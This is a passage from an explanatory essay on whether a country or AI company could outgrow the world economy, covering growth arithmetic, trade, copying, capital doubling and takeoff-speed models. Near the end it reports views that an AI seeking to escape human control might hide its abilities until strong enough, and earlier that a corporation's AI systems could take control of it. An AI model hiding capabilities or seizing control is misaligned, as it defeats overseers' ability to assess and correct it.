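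A more technical essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, lists what would slow this down. With factories staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about 11 months. Costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and delays before goods and buildings come into use raise the doubling time to 1.2 years, and it rises to about 2.2 years if people also consume a large part of the output. These figures apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its overall production for the first time.

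Growth at these rates would still be exponential. The rate depends on production methods and on how much a country reinvests, not on its size. If A and B automated on the same day and reinvested equally, both economies would double every year or two and their shares would stay at 60 and 40 percent. In Davidson's model, the larger country outgrows the smaller one only because its size also brings better technology, so its dominance depends on keeping that technology from the other.

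A head start could still make a large difference. Binder points out that when economies double every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. With that lead and growth rate, the United States would go from producing a third as much as the rest of the world to producing a third more, or 57 percent of the total. A smaller lead, or a slower start, might leave it below half.

Differences in saving could have a similar effect. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. The country with the best AI might therefore not grow fastest. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could fall behind in building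 advanced AI but still become industrially dominant. A government that can hold down consumption would have at least one advantage in industrial growth.

### Trade and the half-of-output threshold

In Davidson's model, the largest single country outgrows all the others if there is no trade or copying. The United States could do this from a starting share of 25 percent, because China starts with only about 20 percent. But countries that trade can use each other's materials, machines and skills, so Davidson treats countries that trade extensively as one economy, whose growth rate depends on their combined output.

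If the other countries form a trading bloc without the United States, the bloc starts with 75 percent of world output and grows three times as fast. The difference in 1/*Y* is now 1/25 − 1/75, or 1/37.5. American output therefore rises only from 25 to 37.5 by the time the bloc's output becomes infinite, and the American share falls towards zero. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country has to start with more than half of world output.

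Davidson doubts that the United States could reach this threshold through clever trade deals. Since it would fall behind without trade, it would have little bargaining power, and other countries could insist on deals that left every country's share unchanged. He also points out that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past century.

An early lead in AI might raise the leading country's share of world output enough. In the example, everyone gets the technology at the same time, but a leader could grow faster for some years before the others started. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 73 percent of world output. The same rise would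 take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of world output. These figures illustrate how large a rise is needed, but one example from a slower era is not enough to estimate how likely it is.

A group of allies might reach the threshold more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Their combined 50.5 percent is just enough. But with so small a majority, the bloc would have to grow about 4,850-fold to reach 99 percent, if its rivals also traded freely and had the same technology. If Canada left, the bloc would produce less than the rest of the world. In practice, the allies would first have to increase their share, most likely by getting advanced AI earlier or denying it to their rivals.

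The threshold also depends on how well the rest of the world works together. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo described a toy model in which each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Every project can use the published discoveries and its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most technology, even if the others together discover far more, because the others do not share their secrets with each other.

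Kokotajlo thought that rivals would find it harder to share AI research than to organise an embargo, since research depends more on a few talented people who talk face to face. If so, a country with less than half of world output might outgrow rivals who traded goods but did not share ideas. Followers who pooled everything could keep up more easily, but each would have to give up hope of getting ahead of the others.

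### Cutting off foreign suppliers

Davidson's equation treats output as a single quantity, but a real economy needs many different products, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips depend on a long chain of firms in different countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

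Davidson imagines that the United States already produces more than half of world output and suddenly cuts off trade. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the American share would be unchanged, and the country could still outgrow the rest. But if American output fell from 60 to 20 because the country lost essential suppliers, while the rest of the world's output fell only from 40 to 20, the two would be the same size and the United States would have lost its advantage. A majority of world output is therefore enough to outgrow the rest only if the leader can replace its imports about as well as its rivals can replace theirs.

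Gradual decoupling would be easier. The leader could build up its own suppliers while still trading, so its output would keep rising, but more slowly than otherwise. Davidson thinks that if the economy doubles every few weeks, a government might accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for lasting dominance. This assumes new suppliers can be ready within weeks or months. If it took three years to replace ASML's machines while the rest of the economy doubled every month, the delay would matter a great deal.

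The leader might not need to stop trading. If its partners know that it can go ahead without them, it can demand terms under which everyone becomes richer but its own share keeps rising. Davidson considers this possible in principle. But the buyers may learn from the leader's goods and services how to compete with it.

### Copying from the leader

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can learn from what it has done. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Another is o1, an OpenAI model that gives better answers when it has more computing power to reason with. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement alone, which included a graph of this effect, made similar models much easier to build.

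In the model, the leader's size advantage depends on how many years ahead it is, and copying shortens that lead. In Davidson's calculation with a two-year doubling time, a 14-year lead makes the leader 128 times as large as the follower. If copying cuts the lead to two years, the leader is only twice as large.

A country that wanted to keep its lead would have to guard against hackers and spies and stop its own companies from selling many of their best products. Foreign companies can train AI models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both expect to gain. But other German companies may learn from the robot, and the seller has no reason to care that this reduces the American share of future output. The government would have to ban the sale or make the buyers pay for what their country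 learns. A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run, even if it raised the country's share of future output.

Davidson doubts that the American government would make this effort by default. Companies would lobby against losing foreign customers, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies just to dominate them. He thinks it would be more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. A coalition might also try to outgrow authoritarian countries, and export controls on AI chips are already a small step in that direction. Davidson says a bloc led by China could likewise try to outgrow its rivals.

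He also expects much of the new technology to end up abroad because AI is most useful when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in existing German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains, but a single company could charge much more.

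Like the exported shoe machine, these robots would not by themselves let anyone in Germany design better ones. Davidson asks whether American companies might instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy the technology. Such a restriction would be harder to enforce if the robots could build complete copies of themselves. Whoever controlled them could reproduce that generation without understanding how it worked, but would still depend on the Americans for the next one.

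Binder also expects production to spread widely. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, since it needs no large workforce and many countries have enough raw materials. To stop this spread, governments would have to prevent every country from importing or developing the necessary robots and AI, and any country that refused to cooperate would become vastly richer within a few years.

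### How fast followers could copy superhuman technology

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was overestimating copying. In a written exchange about the essay, he imagined an AI boom in China that made its technology and economy advance 100 times faster than normal. American engineers could buy a new Chinese product, but they would still need about as long as today to take it apart, work out how it was made and set up production. By then the product would probably be obsolete. Some designs might be too complicated for any human to understand, and others might depend on manufacturing steps that people could not carry out.

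He also expected fewer leaks than he had in 2019, because he was now imagining research done entirely by AI systems in a data centre. No human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody for a foreign government to recruit or a rival to hire. The leader's AI systems would also be better at defending its computers than the follower's would be at breaking into them.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would become harder, but thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. Companies reveal more by selling products and publishing results. He also saw no reason for invention to speed up more than copying. Copying involves the same kind of work as inventing, with the finished product as an extra clue, so AI should help with both. Faster transport and faster adoption of new products would help followers too.

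The 2^(*L*/*D*) rule shows how much this matters. Suppose copying a typical advance takes three years today. If growth becomes 100 times faster, the doubling time falls from 30 years to 3.6 months.

| Speed of copying compared with today | Time needed to copy | Doublings in that time | Leader's size relative to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 years | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 months | 1 | 2 |
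| 100 times faster | 11 days | 0.1 | 1.07 |

If the two economies are otherwise equal, the leader needs a lead of about 6.6 doublings, or about two years at this pace, to hold 99 percent of their joint output. Kokotajlo's argument therefore requires copying to stay almost as slow as it is today. For Davidson's argument, copying needs to speed up only tenfold, rather than 100-fold, to keep the leader at only twice the follower's size.

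Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that even having just twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology (the time output takes to double at today's growth rates), enough for military dominance.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind human engineers trying to copy the work of superhuman AI. He accepted that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superhuman AI workers. Davidson had assumed that China would be about six months behind the United States and that Europe could use both countries' AI.

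Kokotajlo replied that six months could be a huge gap during a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software without more chips. Davidson estimated that in a very fast explosion, the leader might have an advantage equivalent to a million times more computing power. This might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. He agreed that German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to copy American products.

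Davidson expected the software explosion to run out of easy improvements eventually. Followers would then reach about the same level of AI, and if factories and robots still needed many years to multiply, they would have time to compete. Kokotajlo thought the software and industrial booms would overlap. By the time the followers had comparable AI, he said, the leader might already control more than half of the machinery that mattered for further growth and could cut the others off.

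Here the outcome depends on how quickly physical production doubles. With a six-month lead, the United States would get the necessary 1.6 doublings ahead of the rest of the world only if production doubled at least every 3.8 months. If it doubled once a year, as in Binder's estimate, the same lead would raise the American share only from 25 to about 32 percent.

Kokotajlo thought that superhuman AI might do far better than existing machinery allows. He gave a more than 5 percent but less than 50 percent chance that AI systems could develop microscopic machines that build copies of themselves in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. Neither had much evidence, since nobody has built such machines.

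Kokotajlo also argued that a country much smaller than the United States might outgrow the world if it was six months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was a hypothetical Israel with 5 percent of the world's computing power, but he conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly.

The two also disagreed about what it would mean if most of the new factories were outside the leading country. Kokotajlo compared them to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in Africa, India and the Americas, which did not put the local people in charge. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but noted that output from a factory in Germany counts as German and that the German government can tax it. Germany's ability to keep taxing it might depend on whether the leading country still needed German workers and factories and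 whether it respected German law.

### Whether a dominant position would last

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the bloc's members could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do. Members might also find a way to commit to staying together, perhaps with the help of AI. He is more convinced that they might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group would use to exclude the others. If the winner is a single country, its government could stop any part from breaking away.

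Even a country that produced nearly everything might be unable to dominate a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He said a country so far ahead would probably find a way to neutralise nuclear weapons eventually, but admitted this was more speculative.

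Followers could also catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. In the example with A and B, suppose that neither country can produce more than 6,000. A reaches this level after 33 years, when it produces 98 percent of world output. B reaches it 16.7 years later, and their outputs are then equal.

Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by seizing resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all others combined. If A claimed 98 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, B could later match its technology but would have far fewer resources to use it on.

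This doesn't require the leader to take a larger share of resources than its share of world output. A country with 90 percent of output that took 90 percent of the resources would turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. But a country with 60 percent of output would need some further advantage to take nearly everything, such as being able to keep others out of space after getting there first. Davidson was unsure whether such an advantage exists. Other countries might foresee this and try to stop it, although the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to leave their territory alone.

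## Calculations for a single company

A company would start much further behind the rest of the world than a country would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, while the combined yearly sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, equal about a thousandth of it. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson considered whether one company could still outgrow everyone else and concluded that this was plausible but unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, a way to use it to produce physical goods, enough time before rivals caught up, and a government that left it alone.

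### From a monopoly on AI to machines

In Davidson's scenario, one company is the first to automate AI research, and its software improves rapidly. The lead might last only months, so the company tries to extend it. It could buy most of the world's AI chips, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or because its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. It could also lobby for rules that favour it, or sabotage its rivals by hacking them. Davidson expects AI systems eventually to do far more mental work than humans, so a company that gained a monopoly this way would control nearly all the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

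But to make steel or grow food, the company also needs machines, buildings and vehicles, which economists call physical capital. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion. He assumes that the company has to own more of it than everyone else combined. The company couldn't afford to buy that much. Even $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would buy only 0.25% of the stock each year.

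One reader objected that a company with so much skilled labour might not need half the world's capital, because it could get more out of each machine. That would make the task easier, but the company would still have to expand its capital enormously.

### How fast the capital would have to double

The company's best chance is to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival matches its AI, which Davidson calls a generous assumption. If the capital can reproduce itself in a month, it doubles nine times:

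$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

This is more than the $400 trillion that everyone else holds. At its current growth rate of about 3 percent a year, their stock would hardly change in the meantime.

When readers questioned the calculation, Davidson suggested less generous figures of a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital. The company then has to grow 1,600-fold, or double about 10.6 times.

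| Starting capital | Lead | Doublings needed to reach $400 trillion | Doubling time required | Final capital if it doubles once a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 8.6 | 32 days | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 10.6 | 17 days | $0.35 trillion |

Davidson expects capital to double about once a year when AI first becomes able to do all human mental work, and Binder's estimate is similar. At that rate, the company would end up with less than half a percent of the world's capital in either case.

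The required doubling times assume a constant pace. A company that built one generation of robots after another would probably get better at it, so later doublings would take less time. If the doubling time starts at *D* and the pace of production doubles with every *r* doublings of the capital, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (*r* ÷ 0.69) × (1 − 2^(−*n*/*r*))

One reader suggested that the growth rate might double with every three doublings of the capital. In that case, 10.6 doublings take about four times the initial doubling time. A company with a six-month lead could then start with a doubling time of a month and a half, instead of 17 days, and still finish in time. If it started at one month, it would finish in four months. But if the growth rate doubled only with every six doublings, a company starting at one month would need slightly longer than its six-month lead.

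A company that starts slowly, with an initial doubling time of a year, would need about four years even if its growth accelerated as the reader assumes.

### When the race begins

Davidson originally asked how fast machines could reproduce as soon as AI matched human workers. His reason was that manufacturers learn by doing. Suppose a rival catches up in AI while the rest of the world still has more physical capital than the company. When the rest of the world next doubles its capital, it will build more machines than the company has ever built, and learn more from them. From then on, its stock of machines will be larger than the company's and grow faster.

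He later decided that the important moment was the end of the software intelligence explosion. Until then, the leader's AI may be so much better than its rivals' that it learns far more from each machine. So the company would need its fast-reproducing robots somewhat later than he had assumed, and would have more time and better AI to develop them. It might also learn more by building ten generations in a row, correcting mistakes each time, than the rest of the world would by building the same number of machines at once.

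These points made Davidson think a company's chances were better than he had first said. He suggested that, on the most plausible route, the doubling time might be about a month at the end of the software explosion and fall further after that. He built a simple model of the race, but would still bet against the company on economic grounds alone.

Much of his doubt comes from how slowly the number of robots grows today. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how quickly automated industry could grow, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The essay estimates that fully automated factories could reproduce about once a year with current physical technology. It argues that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, but only in a later stage that relies on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale. A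 company with a six-month lead would have to achieve most of this speedup before its rivals caught up.

### Suppliers that can wait

The company could move faster by using the knowledge and machines of existing firms, but those firms might demand a large share of the gains. Davidson's main example is ASML. If the leading AI company offers it a bad deal for help making better chip machines, ASML can wait six months and work with the runner-up. A few other firms in the chip supply chain, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, might have similar bargaining power.

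Kokotajlo thought a company with superhuman AI would find a way around them. It could buy ASML in a hostile takeover, hack it, hire its employees or pay its suppliers to sell to the company instead. Davidson replied that firms like ASML already protect themselves against hackers, and keep important knowledge on machines without an internet connection or in their employees' heads. He expected that buying from ASML's suppliers would still take the company many months, because ASML's factories contain many years of those suppliers' output.

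A delay of several months would use up the whole lead. ASML's bargaining power, however, depends on having a runner-up to wait for. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might use sabotage to keep anyone else from developing superhuman AI for years. The leader would then have more time to build its own factories, and its suppliers would have no other buyer.

### What governments might do

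A government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could also produce weapons. Davidson imagines the company lobbying hard, fighting competition lawsuits and trying to make the government dependent on its services. It could also warn that shutting it down would damage the economy.

Governments can restrict a single product quickly. In 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities, as Binder notes. Restricting sales of a model is a much smaller step than taking over its developer, but the episode suggests that officials would notice a company trying to build most of the world's factories.

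Intervention might also help the leader. Kokotajlo imagines a government merging the country's AI projects in an emergency to beat China, with most of the chips going to the most advanced company's AI systems. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had pictured a corporation gaining control of the United States government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, rather than fighting a war against it. The corporation's own AI systems would probably have taken control of it first. Output matters much less on this route, since small groups have often gained control of much larger ones.

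### Whether a company could pull ahead gradually

The company in Davidson's calculation depends on a sudden burst of software progress. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo assumed more gradual progress but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

To support his claim that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, he borrowed the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

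One commenter doubted that the Germany of 1939 would keep its military strength if sent back to 1910, because it would lose the trade and supply networks that its army relied on. A company would have this problem more severely, since it depends on the surrounding economy for almost everything. A company with technology from 30 years in the future is also much smaller than a whole country that is 30 years ahead.

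Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, meaning they would stop publishing, live on money from investors or governments, and keep using everyone else's public research. In a later review, he stood by his claim about how valuable a lead would be but withdrew his claim that a company could easily maintain one. He wrote that if a project produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

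Christiano had a different objection, about money. A project that could take over the world because it had more computing power than all the others combined would already have to account for a large share of world spending. Suppose AI has become so important that 40 percent of all spending goes on computing. A project with more than half of the computing power would then account for more than 20 percent of world spending. Christiano said this would be a coalition of states rather than a "project". The project could cost much less only if the market had badly underpriced the inputs, because other buyers would normally bid up the price of anything so valuable.

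Christiano also considered a project that had more computing power than any single rival but only a small fraction of the world's total. This would be enough only if one large project were far more productive than several smaller ones with more computing power combined. The smaller projects would then gain a lot by pooling their resources, and it would be a gigantic market failure if they didn't. He considered such a failure possible but wanted to know why it would happen. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant this kind of project and was not sure whether his argument implied a market failure.

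Size probably helps in AI. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that a developer trains a model once and can run any number of copies. With twice the computing power, it can run twice as many copies, and a larger budget justifies spending more on training each model. Epoch AI concludes that AI systems have increasing returns to scale, which would favour the largest developer. But investors can see this too, and if they put their money into that developer, its share of world spending should rise visibly before it dominates.

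Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about countries. Christiano thought that a major power might well pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

### Selling and hoarding

A company that wants to dominate has to decide whether to sell its best technology in the meantime or keep it to itself. Selling earns money for more chips and researchers, but it also makes customers more productive and may help them learn to compete with the company. If the company keeps the technology to itself, it preserves its advantage but has to find the money elsewhere.

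Christiano thought hoarding technology would usually fail. Other companies license their private technology to each other, so each has access to far more than it invented. A hoarder earns less and falls behind in computing power. Christiano argued that if its technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world simply by selling products.

Kokotajlo accepted this for the long run but thought that a few years might be enough. Google had for years covered the losses of its AI company DeepMind, which were roughly a billion dollars a year, and he thought investors would surely be even more generous to a company that seemed close to matching human intelligence.

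Very fast growth makes this harder. If the rest of the economy doubles every year, a fund of fixed size falls to an eighth of its original share within three years. Investors who could easily support the leading project at the start might then no longer have enough money to keep it ahead. Kokotajlo conceded some of this, but suggested that a government could tax the economy and pass the money to a secret project, so that the project's funds would grow along with everyone else's income.

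A company may also be able to sell without revealing much. One commenter gave the example of Google, which lets people use its search engine without revealing its algorithms. AI developers can do the same by keeping a model on their own servers, and the leading ones already hold back some stronger models. Kokotajlo later imagined a company that kept its best AI and machines for itself and sold the next best. It could earn money from drugs, films, software and advice, spend it on raw materials and labour, and use those to build its own factories. He said the money would be nearly worthless once the company had outgrown everyone else.

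This plan needs the factories as well as the sales. A company that only sells also makes the rest of the world richer, by an amount that depends on how much of the gain the company keeps. Suppose the company produces 1 unit of output and the rest of the world produces 99, and the company's technology then adds 900 to world output. If it keeps 10 percent of the gain, it ends up with 91 out of 1,000, or about 9 percent of the total. If it keeps 60 percent, it ends up with 541, or about 54 percent. However large the gain, the company's share of world output cannot rise much above the share of the gain it keeps, and innovators have usually kept only a small part.

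A monopolist might keep much more of the gains from its innovation than other innovators have. Davidson also thought diffusion would be a smaller problem for a company than for a country, because a single company can refuse any deal that would help others catch up.

### Sharing the gains without sharing control

A company that sells shares raises money without revealing how its technology works, but it gives up part of its profit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings set out who would gain from its growth and who would make its decisions.

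Amazon was to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the IPO and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. These shares carry no votes. The seven founders together own about 10 percent, but one special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. A separate trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Members of the public who buy shares get part of any increase in value but cannot outvote the founders.

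If Anthropic's value rose by $1 trillion, about $284 billion would go to Amazon and Google and about $100 billion to the founders. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amazon and Google have millions of shareholders, many abroad. A company could therefore produce a very large share of world output while most of the profit belonged to other people.

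Suppliers also share in the gains. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They profit when Anthropic buys computing power and again if its shares rise. Google also develops AI models that compete with Claude, so it gains something even when it loses a customer to Anthropic. Hanson suggested in 2008 that firms with shares in each other would tolerate a bigger gap between winner and loser.

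Customers gain whenever Claude is worth more to them than it costs. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Customers can leave for a competitor if the price rises too far, which gives them some protection that the shareholders lack, though a monopoly would remove it.

None of these groups could easily stop a company that had already outgrown the rest of the world economy. Shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims, and suppliers have influence only while the company needs them. If Kokotajlo is right that money would be nearly worthless by then, a legal right to 14.7 percent of the company might not be worth much either. These groups would have more influence earlier, while the company still needed capital, chips and customers.

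### How large AI developers are now

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The two companies calculate their yearly rates differently, according to *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17B last quarter* (Khaleej Times, 2026), but either way their revenue is a small share of world output. That output is about $100 trillion, so Anthropic's share is roughly 0.07 percent and OpenAI's is roughly 0.05 percent.

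Even these percentages overstate output, because a company's contribution to world output is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, and AI developers buy a great deal. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion, more than half of its revenue over the same period.

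Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and slightly more than that in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue then rose 2.4-fold in the second quarter and 1.5-fold in the third. At the third-quarter pace, it would double about every five and a half months and reach half of today's world output in a little over four years, after nine or ten more doublings.

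There is little reason to expect that pace to last. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was still about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Anthropic reportedly sees a $30 trillion market for its products. Even if it won all of that market at today's size, its revenue would be less than a third of world output.

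Anthropic's capital is closer to what Davidson's calculation requires. Its public and private share sales raised over $107 billion, a little under half of his $250 billion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, close to his $1 trillion. But nearly all of these commitments are for computing power and the infrastructure behind it, much of which Anthropic will rent. Anthropic can use the chips to run more copies of Claude, but making more chips requires factories, machines and suppliers that other companies own.

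## What models of AI takeoff speed assume about spread

The calculations for countries and companies assumed a lead and a growth rate, then worked out how far the leader could get. Forecasters of AI takeoff try to estimate the growth itself. Some of their models describe the whole world economy and others a single AI company, but most include little about how an advance spreads from a company to the world economy. Applying a model's results for one to the other can therefore lead to conclusions that the model doesn't support.

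### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. To double in four years, it would have to grow by an average of 19 percent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

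The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, one explosive year after three ordinary ones would count as a slow takeoff. Even with this rule, a takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition when people had only one year of unusual growth as a warning. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year for three years and then by 84 percent in the fourth. It has doubled over the four years, because 1.03³ × 1.84 is just over 2. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow.

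Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because he thought that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already change the world a great deal. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transforms the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

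But for the slower doubling to come first, businesses all over the world would have to use the slightly worse AI enough to noticeably raise world output. The test therefore depends on diffusion as well as on AI research. Christiano thought that today's AI takes a long time to put to use, that very powerful AI would take little time, and that the systems in between would fall somewhere in the middle.

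### Whether world output would move first

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on the essay followed by a conversation, Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He did not expect growth to reach 30 percent first.

Much of his argument is about rules and habits that slow the use of new technology. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Governments could raise world output a great deal by opening borders and letting people build more houses, but they don't, and he expected them to restrict AI house-builders too. An AI powerful enough to get around the rules wouldn't have to wait for permission. He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype,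 far ahead of anything on sale.

He also argued that an AI system with 95 percent of the necessary technology might have much less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. An AI with the goal of escaping human control might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed, which would keep its economic effect small.

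The arguments about bureaucracy and prototypes are the stronger part of Yudkowsky's case because they don't require a sudden jump in ability. World output would stay on trend even if AI improved smoothly, as long as businesses took longer to adopt each system than researchers took to make it obsolete. Christiano's argument about profits only partly answers this. Yudkowsky granted that someone might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, but this wouldn't double world output. AI companies already attract investors with sales that are tiny compared with world output.

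Another of Yudkowsky's examples was the sudden rise of humans, who achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. Christiano made the good point that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make tools, so it could easily leave large improvements unused. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such improvements earlier. Yudkowsky still thought the example showed that a small change in design can produce a very general intelligence.

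In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for nearer-term events on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave less than 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This counts in favour of Yudkowsky's view that abilities can arrive abruptly. It does not settle the test of world output, because Christiano had said a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

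### Models of one world economy

In 2023, two years before his essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson published a compute-centric model of takeoff. It starts from an estimate of how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do any mental task, using the human brain as a guide. Better software reduces the amount needed, so the model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power and software efficiency each increase tenfold, effective compute increases 100-fold.

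An AI with less than the full amount of effective compute can do some of the tasks. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI can do 20 percent of the tasks to when it can do them all. If this step took 10,000 times more effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold every year, the step would last four years. But AI would also be doing a rising share of the research on chips and software during that time, so effective compute would grow faster and the step would be shorter. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

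Research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. A common way to write this is

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*

where *S* is the efficiency of the software, *R* is research effort and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *S* is then *R* ÷ *S*^*β*. If *β* is 1, researchers have to double their effort every time efficiency doubles, just to keep up the same growth rate. AI can provide that extra effort, and growth speeds up if it provides more than the rising difficulty uses up.

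Output, chips and research in this model are world totals. The largest training run uses a share of the world's computing power, and the whole economy benefits from the resulting AI as soon as it can do a task and there are enough chips to run it. The model has no separate companies or countries that could keep techniques secret from each other. It can therefore show how fast world output might accelerate if diffusion were nearly immediate, but not whether it would be.

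Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) has a similar core but treats investment in more detail. It divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary machinery, as a planner who cared about future consumption would. It adds an extra cost to very fast expansion to represent delays such as the time to build a factory. This makes GATE more realistic about physical production, but it still describes one economy with one level of technology.

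The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post from a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, compares the dates these models produce. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would match humans at nearly everything by 2040. With newer data on computing power and software, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034. Both models also cover the period after AI takes over all AI research, which matters most for whether a leader could pull away, but neither Davidson nor the GATE paper says the model was designed to handle that period well.

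### A model of one leading project

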